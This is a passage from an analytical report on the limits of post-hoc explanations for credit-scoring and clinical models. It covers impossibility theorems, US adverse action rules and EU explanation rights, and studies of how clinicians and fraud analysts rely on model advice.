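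Günther and colleagues prove this for the set of all differentiable functions and for functions that always stay very close to a straight line. Adding a wave to the line that repeats every euro and moves the score by at most 0.001 would have an effect too small for an applicant to notice. But it could change the gradient by up to 6.3 per €1,000, more than 60 times the slope of the line in this example.

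### Results for counterfactuals, Shapley values and anchors

The other explanation methods follow a similar pattern.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with known limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| Counterfactual | Any differentiable function, or a decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth, or a function with a known limit on its slope |
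| Marginal Shapley values | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |

The result for Shapley values is less obvious than the one for gradients, because Shapley values depend on the model's outputs across much of the table. But with 20 features, an explanation has only 20 attributions, which summarise more than a million averages, one for each subset of features. Very different models can therefore have the same attributions. The Shapley and anchor theorems are about trees, so applying them to deep networks is an inference, but it seems reasonable because a large network can closely imitate a deep tree.

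Limits on the model help because the result for one row then also constrains the results for similar rows. Suppose the model's score can change by at most 0.01 for every €100 of income, a kind of limit called Lipschitz continuity. With an approval threshold of 0.50, a counterfactual that scores 0.55 would still be approved if the applicant's income ended up €500 lower than planned. The recipient needs the score as well as the decision, because an approval at exactly 0.50 would leave no margin.

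A limit on the slope is not enough to make a gradient informative, because the slope could still reverse immediately. If the gradient of 0.10 per €1,000 can change by at most 0.05 for each further €1,000, a raise of €1,000 adds between 0.075 and 0.125 to the score, but a raise of €4,000 could add anything from 0 to 0.80. The gradient counts as informative under the definition by Günther and colleagues, but it would hardly help someone planning the larger raise. They acknowledge that their definition doesn't measure how informative an explanation is.

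Two kinds of explanation are informative even for very complex models. An anchor without exceptions gives the model's decision for every row it covers. If a counterfactual is proven to be the nearest one, every closer row also gets a refusal, though the usual search methods can't provide that proof. The paper's new title fits these results better than the old one.

### Why attributions can miss the direction of a change

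Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They studied methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that satisfy two of the Shapley axioms: linearity, and efficiency relative to the average score, which they call completeness.

Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone, and one applicant scores 0.30 when the average is 0.50. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be −0.20. As long as the average stays at 0.50, the attribution is the same whether the curve near the applicant's income rises or dips before rising. The applicant therefore can't tell from the attribution whether a small raise would help. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up one curve per feature.

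The theorems also assume that the set of possible models is moderately rich, such as one that includes piecewise linear functions with enough pieces. Under these conditions, no test based on the attributions can beat random guessing in the worst case. For example, if a test detects a rising score at least 80% of the time for every model whose score rises, it also wrongly reports a rise at least 80% of the time for some model whose score falls. The same limit applies to choosing a change that would help an applicant and to checking whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature.

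The theorems don't cover gradients, because gradients are not complete. Gradients also correctly describe the effect of very small changes. *VARSHAP* (2025) responds to the theorems by proposing a more local kind of attribution, because a model's behaviour far from the applicant can change SHAP values arbitrarily.

Attributions can also fail on simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) points out that Bilodeau and colleagues assume functions with many linear pieces, and proves that attributions to single features can fail with just one group of correlated features. It recommends attributing scores to groups of features, and criticises the earlier paper for offering no clear alternative. That criticism seems unfair, because Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question and then querying the model about it directly. They prove that repeated queries work if the model is Lipschitz continuous,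 although their example needs roughly 20,000 queries.

### How irregular trained networks are

These theorems allow for any differentiable function or any deep tree, but a lender's network is trained on real data and could be much smoother than the worst case. The evidence is mixed. In the tests of ABLE, simple surrogates fitted deep networks well over very small neighbourhoods. But when Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were little better than random guessing for inferring the networks' behaviour. More local methods sometimes did better, perhaps because networks trained on tabular data are fairly simple.

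Günther and colleagues reply that a bank is unlikely to use a very strange function, but the applicant can't assume this. The reply is good because F represents what the recipient knows, and a network's smoothness doesn't help a recipient who has no evidence of it.

However, the framework treats every function as either possible or impossible. Someone who has seen tests of many similar networks might reasonably think a jagged one is unlikely, and could learn something from a gradient even without a guarantee that this network isn't jagged. How much they could learn depends on the quality of those tests, which a lender could run and publish for its own model.

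### What the definition leaves out

The definition is also very strict, because an explanation that guarantees nothing about other rows counts as uninformative even if it provides evidence about them. An anchor with 99% precision correctly predicts the model's decision for 99% of the rows it covers, but it is not informative if the model could be a tree of any depth, because the exceptions could be anywhere. A million random queries would reveal the lender's approval rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, but they would still be uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because they settle its output at only a million points.

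The result for additive models raises a similar doubt. If the score is a sum of one curve per feature, each marginal Shapley value is exactly how far that feature's curve, at this applicant's value, is above or below its average. Günther and colleagues prove that these values are still not informative if the curves are trees of any depth. But the values show the applicant exactly how the score came about, and the applicant might reasonably call that a good explanation.

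One objection is that an explanation only has to account for one decision, not help anyone reconstruct the model. Günther and colleagues answer that explanation methods query the model on other rows anyway, and that it is hard to judge an explanation without considering other cases. They consider informativeness necessary for a useful explanation, but not sufficient.

That answer is convincing for someone like the 32-year-old applicant, whose plan depends on how the model treats other rows. It is less convincing for someone who wants to dispute a wrong figure and may only need to know that correcting it would have changed the decision, which is a fact about a single row.

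### Guaranteeing an explanation for a neighbourhood

Stating the region in which an explanation holds can also make it informative. Günther and colleagues propose that providers include this region in an "explanation card". In their example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses an applicant without savings but would approve the same person with savings of 100 marks. The card adds that any larger amount would also lead to approval, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. It also shows that changes in housing or other loans would make no difference, but a new job might.

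Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if and only if it has a stable region. The region may be tiny, but the card has to give its size so the applicant can see whether the advice is useful. In 2025 they doubted that local explanations in their current form were suitable for high-risk decisions, but they now argue that cards could help providers meet some of the EU AI Act's transparency requirements.

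Their card for Shapley values is meant to prevent a different mistake, reading a feature's attribution as the effect of changing that feature. In a heart-disease model, among the 50 patients most similar to one patient, the older ones had higher attributions for age. But raising that patient's age lowered the predicted risk, because age also affected the attributions of other features. The card therefore shows the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the software varies age for each patient in the group. If these two changes are far apart, the doctor should not read the attributions as the effect of getting older.

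A provider can read a decision tree's stable region from its splits. A deep network has no splits, but a provider with its weights can use a verifier, a program that proves properties of a network. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes how verifiers can confirm that, when certain features are fixed, the prediction stays the same for every change to the others within a given distance. This can take a lot of computation. Bassan et al. (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that even highly simplified versions of such local explanations are NP-hard to compute, so no known method is fast in every case.

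Queries alone can support only a weaker claim. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest box around a case in which an explanation stays accurate enough. Their method samples rows in a box, enlarges the box if it finds no failure, and shrinks it otherwise. If the explanation fails in a share p of the box, the chance that Q random queries all miss the failures is at most

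exp(−Qp).

If failures fill a thousandth of the box (p = 0.001), 5,000 queries have less than a 1% chance of missing them all. But the share can be much smaller when the table has many columns. If failures occur only when each of 20 columns is in a particular half of its range, they fill about a millionth of the box, and about 4.8 million queries are needed for a 99% chance of finding one. Dhurandhar and colleagues also have an adaptive version, which samples more rows near the worst ones found so far.

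Showing that an explanation holds for nearly all similar applicants takes much less computation than showing that it holds for all of them. If it holds for 3,000 randomly chosen similar applicants, the lender can be 95% confident that it fails for fewer than 0.1% of all such applicants, however many columns the table has. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with a method that works for any model, but tests it on images and text instead of tables. Such a guarantee allows exceptions, as an imperfect anchor does, so it wouldn't meet the strict definition of informativeness for very complex models, but it might be good enough for an applicant deciding whether to spend a year saving.

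The applicant also has to trust that the lender's explanation is true. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied how outsiders could pool the decisions and explanations they receive and check them for consistency. They proved that the check can take an enormous number of queries, particularly when there are many features. A regulator that wants to check a lender's stated regions may therefore need access to the model's weights.

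## Credit and the legal right to reasons

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, when scoring systems were simple tables of points. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply equally to lenders that use deep networks. In the EU, several newer laws give refused applicants a right to an explanation. In both places, the lender has to turn what it knows about its model into a few sentences and has a lot of freedom in how to do so.

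### What a US refusal notice has to contain

A US lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant about a refusal. The adverse action notice must give the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Regulation B requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons. It isn't enough to write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

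The official commentary on Regulation B adds several details:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if applicants wouldn't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is acceptable, without adding that it was too short.

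A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers the data behind the decision. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS notes in *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The applicant can then check the report for mistakes.

Because a US notice must describe the factors actually scored, marginal averaging seems a safer way to leave features out than conditional averaging. In the earlier example, the model used only credit history, but conditional averaging still gave age half of the attribution, while marginal averaging gave it zero. A notice based on the conditional numbers would list a factor the model never used and suggest age discrimination, which ECOA restricts.

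### Two permitted comparisons

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the principal reasons. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average and select the factors with the largest shortfalls. One method averages over all applicants, and the other over only those whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for approval. Any other method that produces substantially similar results is also acceptable.

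These methods were designed for points systems, which score each factor separately, whereas a deep network produces only one score for the whole row. The closest equivalent for a network is probably to calculate marginal Shapley values with the comparison group as the reference data. For a points system, where the total is the sum of the factor scores, this calculation gives exactly the shortfalls that the commentary describes.

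The table applies this to the refused applicant, who scored 0.30 and has a low income, a high debt ratio and late payments. For the second row, we assume that all eight combinations of these problems are equally common among applicants.

| Comparison group | Income | Debt ratio | Late payments | Reasons in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One applicant with no problems | −0.117 | −0.167 | −0.217 | Late payments, debt ratio, income |
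| All applicants | −0.058 | −0.083 | −0.096 | Late payments, debt ratio, income |
| Approved applicants scoring 0.55 | −0.100 | −0.150 | 0 | Debt ratio, income |
| Approved applicants scoring 0.55 or 0.65, in equal numbers | −0.125 | −0.075 | −0.100 | Income, late payments, debt ratio |

Late payments are the top reason for the denial when this applicant is compared with all applicants, but they drop off the list when the comparison is with those who were only just approved. The approved applicants who scored 0.55 all have late payments too, so late payments don't explain why they got a loan and this applicant didn't. If the lender also counts a score of 0.65 as "slightly above" the minimum of 0.50, income moves from the last reason to the first.

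A lender using only three features could list all of them as reasons and avoid most of the problem. If the model uses 20 features and the lender can give only about four reasons, the comparison group determines which features the applicant is told about. A lender could pick the group that produces the least awkward reasons, so it should choose the group before it looks at any results.

The commentary permits the comparison with barely approved applicants but forbids leaving out a principal reason, and these two rules are in some tension. Replacing the late payments alone would raise this applicant's score by 0.15, as much as replacing the debt ratio. It would be hard to defend a notice that lists the debt ratio but not the late payments just because of which other applicants were near the threshold.

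### From numbers to phrases

Suppose the lender compares the applicant with all applicants. To write the notice, it has to do roughly the following:

1. Discard the features that raised the score, since they aren't reasons for a refusal.
2. Combine columns that describe the same thing.
3. Rank what remains and keep up to four reasons.
4. Translate each one into words.

The second step can change the ranking. Credit files often record late payments in several columns, such as one each for the last three months, six months and year. If the late-payment attribution of −0.096 were split evenly over three such columns, each would get −0.032 and rank below the income attribution of −0.058, so the most important reason would appear to be the least important.

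For the last step, Regulation B provides a sample form with common reasons, and three of them fit this applicant closely:

- Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others
- Excessive obligations in relation to income
- Income insufficient for amount of credit requested

This notice is accurate but contains much less information than the table of eight scores. It omits the size of each effect, the comparison group and the fact that the lender would still refuse the loan if only one of the problems went away.

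Standard phrases can also be wrong for a particular model. In a 2023 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, gave the example of an algorithm that denies someone credit because of their profession. A lender that reported the reason as insufficient income would probably break the law, even though profession and income are related. The CFPB warned lenders not to pick the closest item on the sample form when it doesn't reflect the real reason. This is more likely to matter with deep networks, because they can use many columns that the form doesn't cover.

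### The CFPB's circulars and the April 2026 rule

In its first circular on complex algorithms, from 2022, the CFPB said that a lender can't use a model that is too complicated for it to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. It added in a footnote that because post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, the lender has to be able to validate their accuracy, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

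Both circulars are guidance on how the agency reads the law. A lender's duty to give accurate reasons comes from ECOA and section 1002.9 of Regulation B, so it would remain even if the agency withdrew the circulars.

The CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B on April 22, 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that strongly opposes the new rule, describes the changes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The largest concerns disparate impact, where a practice is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on a protected group. For almost 50 years, Regulation B had treated this as possible discrimination unless the lender had a business need that it couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Since July 21, 2026, the regulation has stated that ECOA doesn't cover such effects. A neutral factor now counts as discrimination only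 if someone designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disadvantage people.

According to NCLC, the rule did not change the section on adverse action notices. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit are asking the federal court for the District of Columbia to strike down the whole rule.

The notice duty remains, but the change affects how explanations can be used. PYMNTS reports a Federal Reserve warning that data such as rent and employment records can act as proxies for protected characteristics. An auditor could use conditional Shapley values to show that a lender's scores follow age or race through such columns. That finding could have started a disparate-impact case under the old rule, but the new rule also requires evidence of intent, which querying the model cannot provide. The finding would still matter for mortgages, which the Fair Housing Act covers,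 and in states with their own laws, such as New York and California.

### US regulators and Colorado in late 2026

Bank regulators have recently said more about explanations but added few requirements. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said on November 16 that AI developers struggle to make their models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable". Barr also called for reducing the risk that AI reinforces biases in consumer lending. Replicability is a weakness of sampled explanations, since two runs on the same refusal can produce different principal reasons.

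The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. On November 4 it published a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI, which it calls "super intelligence". The OCC (2026) lists credit decisions first among the activities covered. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC created no new expectations for banks in the framework and told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. The OCC and two other agencies had already replaced their general guidance on managing model risk in April (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

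Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the OCC's AI guidance for banks for ignoring the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, as well as independent audits of lending models. Guaranteed explanations would add little on their own, because refused applicants can already get the principal reasons. Audits would add more, because an auditor who can query the model can check whether the stated reasons are the true ones, which an applicant cannot do.

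From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state has also adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company can decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

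A full list of the data helps applicants find errors they might miss if given only the reasons. Suppose the credit file wrongly shows a second loan, which inflates the debt ratio. An applicant who reads only "excessive obligations in relation to income" may believe it, but will notice the mistake if both loans are listed. However, a list of 500 columns doesn't show which mistakes are worth correcting, so applicants need the reasons as well.

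### Testing explanation tools on lending models

Lenders have a legal duty to give accurate reasons, and using a well-known method doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), from the nonprofit research organisation FinRegLab, advises lenders to validate each explanation technique's reliability in the setting where they will use it.

FinRegLab and Stanford researchers compared explanation tools from seven companies with open-source methods on credit underwriting models, including neural networks. Some tools reliably identified features that drove the model's decisions, but no tool was best in every respect. Lenders therefore have reason to test a tool on their own model before relying on it for adverse action notices.

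A natural test of a notice is to replace the features it names and check how far the score rises. The loan example shows that this test also needs a reference. One notice might list late payments and the debt ratio as its two reasons, while another lists the debt ratio and income.

| Source of the replacement values | Score after replacing late payments and debt ratio | Score after replacing debt ratio and income |
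|---|---|---|
| Applicant with no problems | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Barely approved applicant, who also has late payments | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Each test gives better results for the notice that came from the same comparison, so a lender that validates its reasons against the reference data used to produce them will tend to get a flattering result. The test can still catch errors, such as a reason that has no effect whichever sensible value replaces the applicant's, but it can't show which comparison is right.

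### Deep networks in actual lending

Lenders rarely publish what kind of model they used to refuse an applicant, so it is hard to say how many of these decisions involve deep networks. But neural networks are used for credit scoring. The credit bureau Equifax sells one called NeuroDecision, constrained so that increasing any one feature can only move the score in one direction.

This constraint makes reasons easier to defend. In an unconstrained network, a bankruptcy might raise some applicants' scores, which a lender would struggle to explain. With the constraint, more late payments can never raise the score. But the principal reason can still depend on the comparison group. It does in the loan example, which already satisfies the constraint because every problem lowers the score in every combination.

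Updating a tabular foundation model's table of past borrowers can change the score that led to a refusal. Applicants may request the reasons later, so the lender needs to keep the old table or compute the reasons when it makes the decision.

### The SCHUFA judgment and the €10 phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where such decisions are allowed, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the decision is necessary for a contract, the person can also ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

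Credit scoring often involves two companies: a bureau that calculates the score and a lender that makes the decision. This once left a gap, because the bureau could say that it had made no decision, while the lender might not know how the bureau had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, when it held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

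In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union then considered what the explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company went to court, claiming that the details were a trade secret.

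The company told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her showed a very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and a second court asked the EU court what she was entitled to.

An expert appointed by the second court had drawn up a demanding list of required disclosures, including the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data would receive the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated with the same rule over a full year, so that CK could check the explanation. These requirements suit a points system, but a deep network has no such intervals, although its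 formula could be disclosed as millions of weights.

The EU court chose a different standard, under which a person can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A complicated model doesn't excuse the company from explaining. The court based this standard on people's need to understand the reasons for a decision so that they can give their point of view and contest it.

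These requirements affect the methods in earlier sections. If a surrogate predicts approval for someone the model refused, it would be hard to argue that the surrogate describes the principles actually applied. The explanation must also let people understand which of their data the company used, which is another reason to avoid attributions that give credit to columns the model doesn't use.

### How varied data would have changed the result

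The Court of Justice of the European Union came close to naming a technique when it said that, for profiling like CK's, the national court could accept an explanation that tells the person how much the outcome would have changed if their data had been different. Any company can produce this information just by querying the model.

The remark doesn't specify which variations to report. The refused loan applicant needs to remove two of the three problems to be approved. A lender could truthfully report that no single change would have led to approval, and the applicant might conclude that the case was hopeless. An explanation that follows the court's suggestion therefore has to include combinations of changes whenever single changes aren't enough.

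Reporting the scores also helps, because an applicant who learns only that three changes would each fail can't tell that two of them would leave the score just 0.05 short of approval.

The court's remark doesn't make counterfactuals compulsory, and the court didn't say that they would always be enough. In CK's case, the company must also explain why the assessment it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal. To do that, it has to explain both calculations, which a list of varied inputs wouldn't do.

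### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to information when disclosure would reveal a trade secret. The EU court rejected this general rule because a data protection authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. A company that considers the information secret must give it to that authority or court, which then decides how much the person can see.

Model-agnostic explanations reduce this conflict, since a company can give reasons without revealing its model's weights. They don't remove it, because each counterfactual discloses the model's decision on another row, and a competitor who collected enough of them could begin to copy the model. The authority can also use its access to check the explanation, which may be the more important benefit for someone like CK, who had received information that didn't match the decision.

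### The credit directive and the AI Act

The GDPR right leaves out many loans because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender may avoid it if an employee genuinely reviews each application. Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 20, 2026, covers many of these loans. It applies whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

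Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, a right to an explanation. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest. The date matters less for credit than for other fields, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

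| Law | When it applies | What the applicant can get |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B (US) | The lender refuses credit or takes other adverse action | The specific principal reasons |
| GDPR (EU) | A solely automated decision with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) (EU) | The creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing | A clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond, and a review |
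| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | A decision based on a high-risk AI system has significant adverse effects | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

None of these laws names LIME, Shapley values or any other method, and they require different information from the lender. Attributions fit the US requirement to give principal reasons, while showing how the result changes with different inputs fits the EU court's remark. Article 86 covers the system's role in the wider procedure, including what employees did with the score, and querying the model can't reveal that.

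### Notices that comply but don't help

Critics often say that technical explanations can satisfy the wording of a law without helping the person affected. The three phrases in the loan notice, for example, are specific, accurate and probably lawful, but an applicant who reads them and spends a year clearing the late payments will be refused again.

One reply is that the notice is meant to help people spot errors and make it harder for lenders to hide discrimination, not to give applicants a plan. A short phrase may be enough for spotting errors. Someone who has never paid late will recognise that "delinquent credit obligations" must be a mistake. This is a fair defence of short notices, but it doesn't help the many applicants whose data are correct.

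The criticism applies less to the EU standard, because the court judges an explanation partly by what the person can do with it. An applicant who can't use the information to contest the decision has a good argument that the information isn't meaningful. It is still unclear how strictly national courts will apply this standard, particularly to deep networks.

Adding the attributions to the notice wouldn't help either, because they don't predict the effect of removing a problem. A sentence about joint changes would help much more: "Under our current model, we would have approved your application if any two of these three problems had been absent." The lender needs only seven more queries to write this sentence, and it should also state how long it will stand by the result.

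## Health care and fraud review: explanations for the professional who decides

Doctors and fraud analysts read an explanation before they decide, unlike a refused loan applicant, who reads one after the decision. They can overrule the model, and they may know things that aren't in the table, such as how ill a patient looks. An explanation is useful to them if it improves their decisions, which is harder to achieve than being understood or liked.

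### Following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice

Researchers call the aim appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. If the model is right in a share a of cases, the share of appropriate decisions is

a × P(follow | model right) + (1 − a) × P(override | model wrong).

More trust makes people more likely to follow the model when it is right and less likely to reject its advice when it is wrong. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time and a new display makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow any advice. The share of correct decisions gains 7.5 points from cases where the model is right and loses 2.5 points from cases where it is wrong. It therefore rises by 5 points even though people are no better at spotting the model's mistakes.

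*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports nearly the same result. The AI in the experiment combined several kinds of data and was right 75% of the time. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with a bare recommendation to 66.9% with the most detailed display, which included explanations, but only because participants followed the advice more often. Over the whole experiment, they overrode 28% of the correct advice and only 39% of the wrong advice. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 75%, better than the average with any of the displays.

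A stricter measure accounts for what the person would have decided alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) applies it to physicians answering medical questions with a language model's help. Physicians switched to correct advice 64% of the time when their own answer was wrong, and resisted wrong advice 65% of the time when their own answer was right. Adding a supporting citation raised the rate of switching to correct advice from 34% to 77%, but lowered the rate of resisting wrong advice from 92% to 35%. The citations made advice more persuasive whether or not it was correct. A list of reasons beside a risk score could easily have the same effect.

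### Experiments with clinicians

Many studies measure whether explanations change professionals' decisions, which is easier than measuring whether they improve them. Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, gave doctors advice about blood products for surgery in three forms: the recommendation alone, with SHAP values, and with SHAP values plus a clinical explanation. The doctors moved their answers towards the advice least when they saw the recommendation alone and most when they saw both SHAP values and a clinical explanation. This shows that a clinical explanation is persuasive, but it improves care only if the advice is better than what the doctors would have done without it.

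*Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians can interpret SHAP values correctly. Fifteen nurses and 15 other clinicians did so in 235 of 240 assessments, and all 30 preferred the display that included the values. The study mainly measured comprehension and self-reported understanding, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have treated a patient differently.

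*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured clinicians' decisions with and without a deep network that recommends insulin doses from hospital records. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first without help, then with the network's dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation that included Shapley interactions between pairs of features. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

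| Help given | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The dose and explanation together were significantly better than no help, mainly for the less experienced clinicians. However, the change from adding the explanation, from 1.01 to 0.89, was not statistically significant. The clinicians saw the same cases in every round, at least a week apart, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

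In ten further cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones, made by shuffling the contributions among the features. The benefit, measured by a score combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed. Junior doctors, who gained most from good explanations, were also harmed most by the faulty ones. So clinicians do take in the content of explanations.

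Other studies suggest that explanations do little to protect against bad advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulated cases. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not pay noticeably more attention to any of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe. Their reports of how useful an explanation was did not match how much they looked at it.

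*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a project that showed ten clinicians Shapley values and two other kinds of explanation for predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. In a thesis from the project, Orlowska reports that the clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions, although only half of the predictions were correct. Even if they accepted every correct one, they must also have accepted about 72% of the wrong ones. The project did not test how often clinicians accepted predictions shown alone, so the explanations may not have caused the high acceptance rate.

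Some results are more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched how well the AI performed. In one of these, researchers varied whether the AI's recommendations were correct, and clinicians who were given explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. However, three of the 11 studies also found over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short.

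### Correcting poor advice without an explanation

Doctors can sometimes improve on a model's advice without seeing its reasons. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A deep network encodes each patient's records, and the system uses the most similar past patients to estimate the risk of death under 12 treatment plans.

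The team gave 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each. Depending on their group, the physicians saw a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or a few options to avoid. They chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time with a single recommendation, although always following that recommendation would have been optimal only 31.8% of the time. The improvement over no advice was not quite statistically significant, but physicians did clearly better with the single recommendation than with the list of options to avoid (42.9%).

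Physicians often adjusted a poor recommendation instead of accepting or rejecting it, for example by choosing a slightly different amount of fluid. A simple count of followed and overridden advice would miss this. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose that exact treatment more often than unaided physicians did, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. Some physicians wrote that the recommendation made them think harder about the patient, which might be a better use of their time than studying a list of attributions.

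### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

Results are easier to measure in fraud review, because the company usually learns later which transactions were fraudulent. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) and *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) studied the same three professional analysts reviewing transactions from the same online retailer. The model was a random forest, not a deep network, and the analysts received only the cases it was unsure about. Of the explanation methods, only LIME was model-agnostic, because TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP work only on tree-based models.

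The 2021 study used a sample in which half the transactions were fraudulent and measured accuracy. The later study kept the real fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, and measured the share of possible revenue lost. Approving a fraudulent transaction counted as a loss of three times its value, and blocking an honest one as a loss of 0.8 times its value. The later study also added two control "explanations", one listing random features and the other listing obviously irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time stamp.

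| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and model score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
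| Data, score and random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

Jesus and colleagues concluded that analysts did best with the data alone, and that explanations recovered some of the accuracy they lost when they saw the model's score. Amarasinghe and colleagues concluded that the model's score made analysts faster and more accurate. They also found that explanations slowed analysts down again without improving their decisions, and that real explanations did no better than random features.

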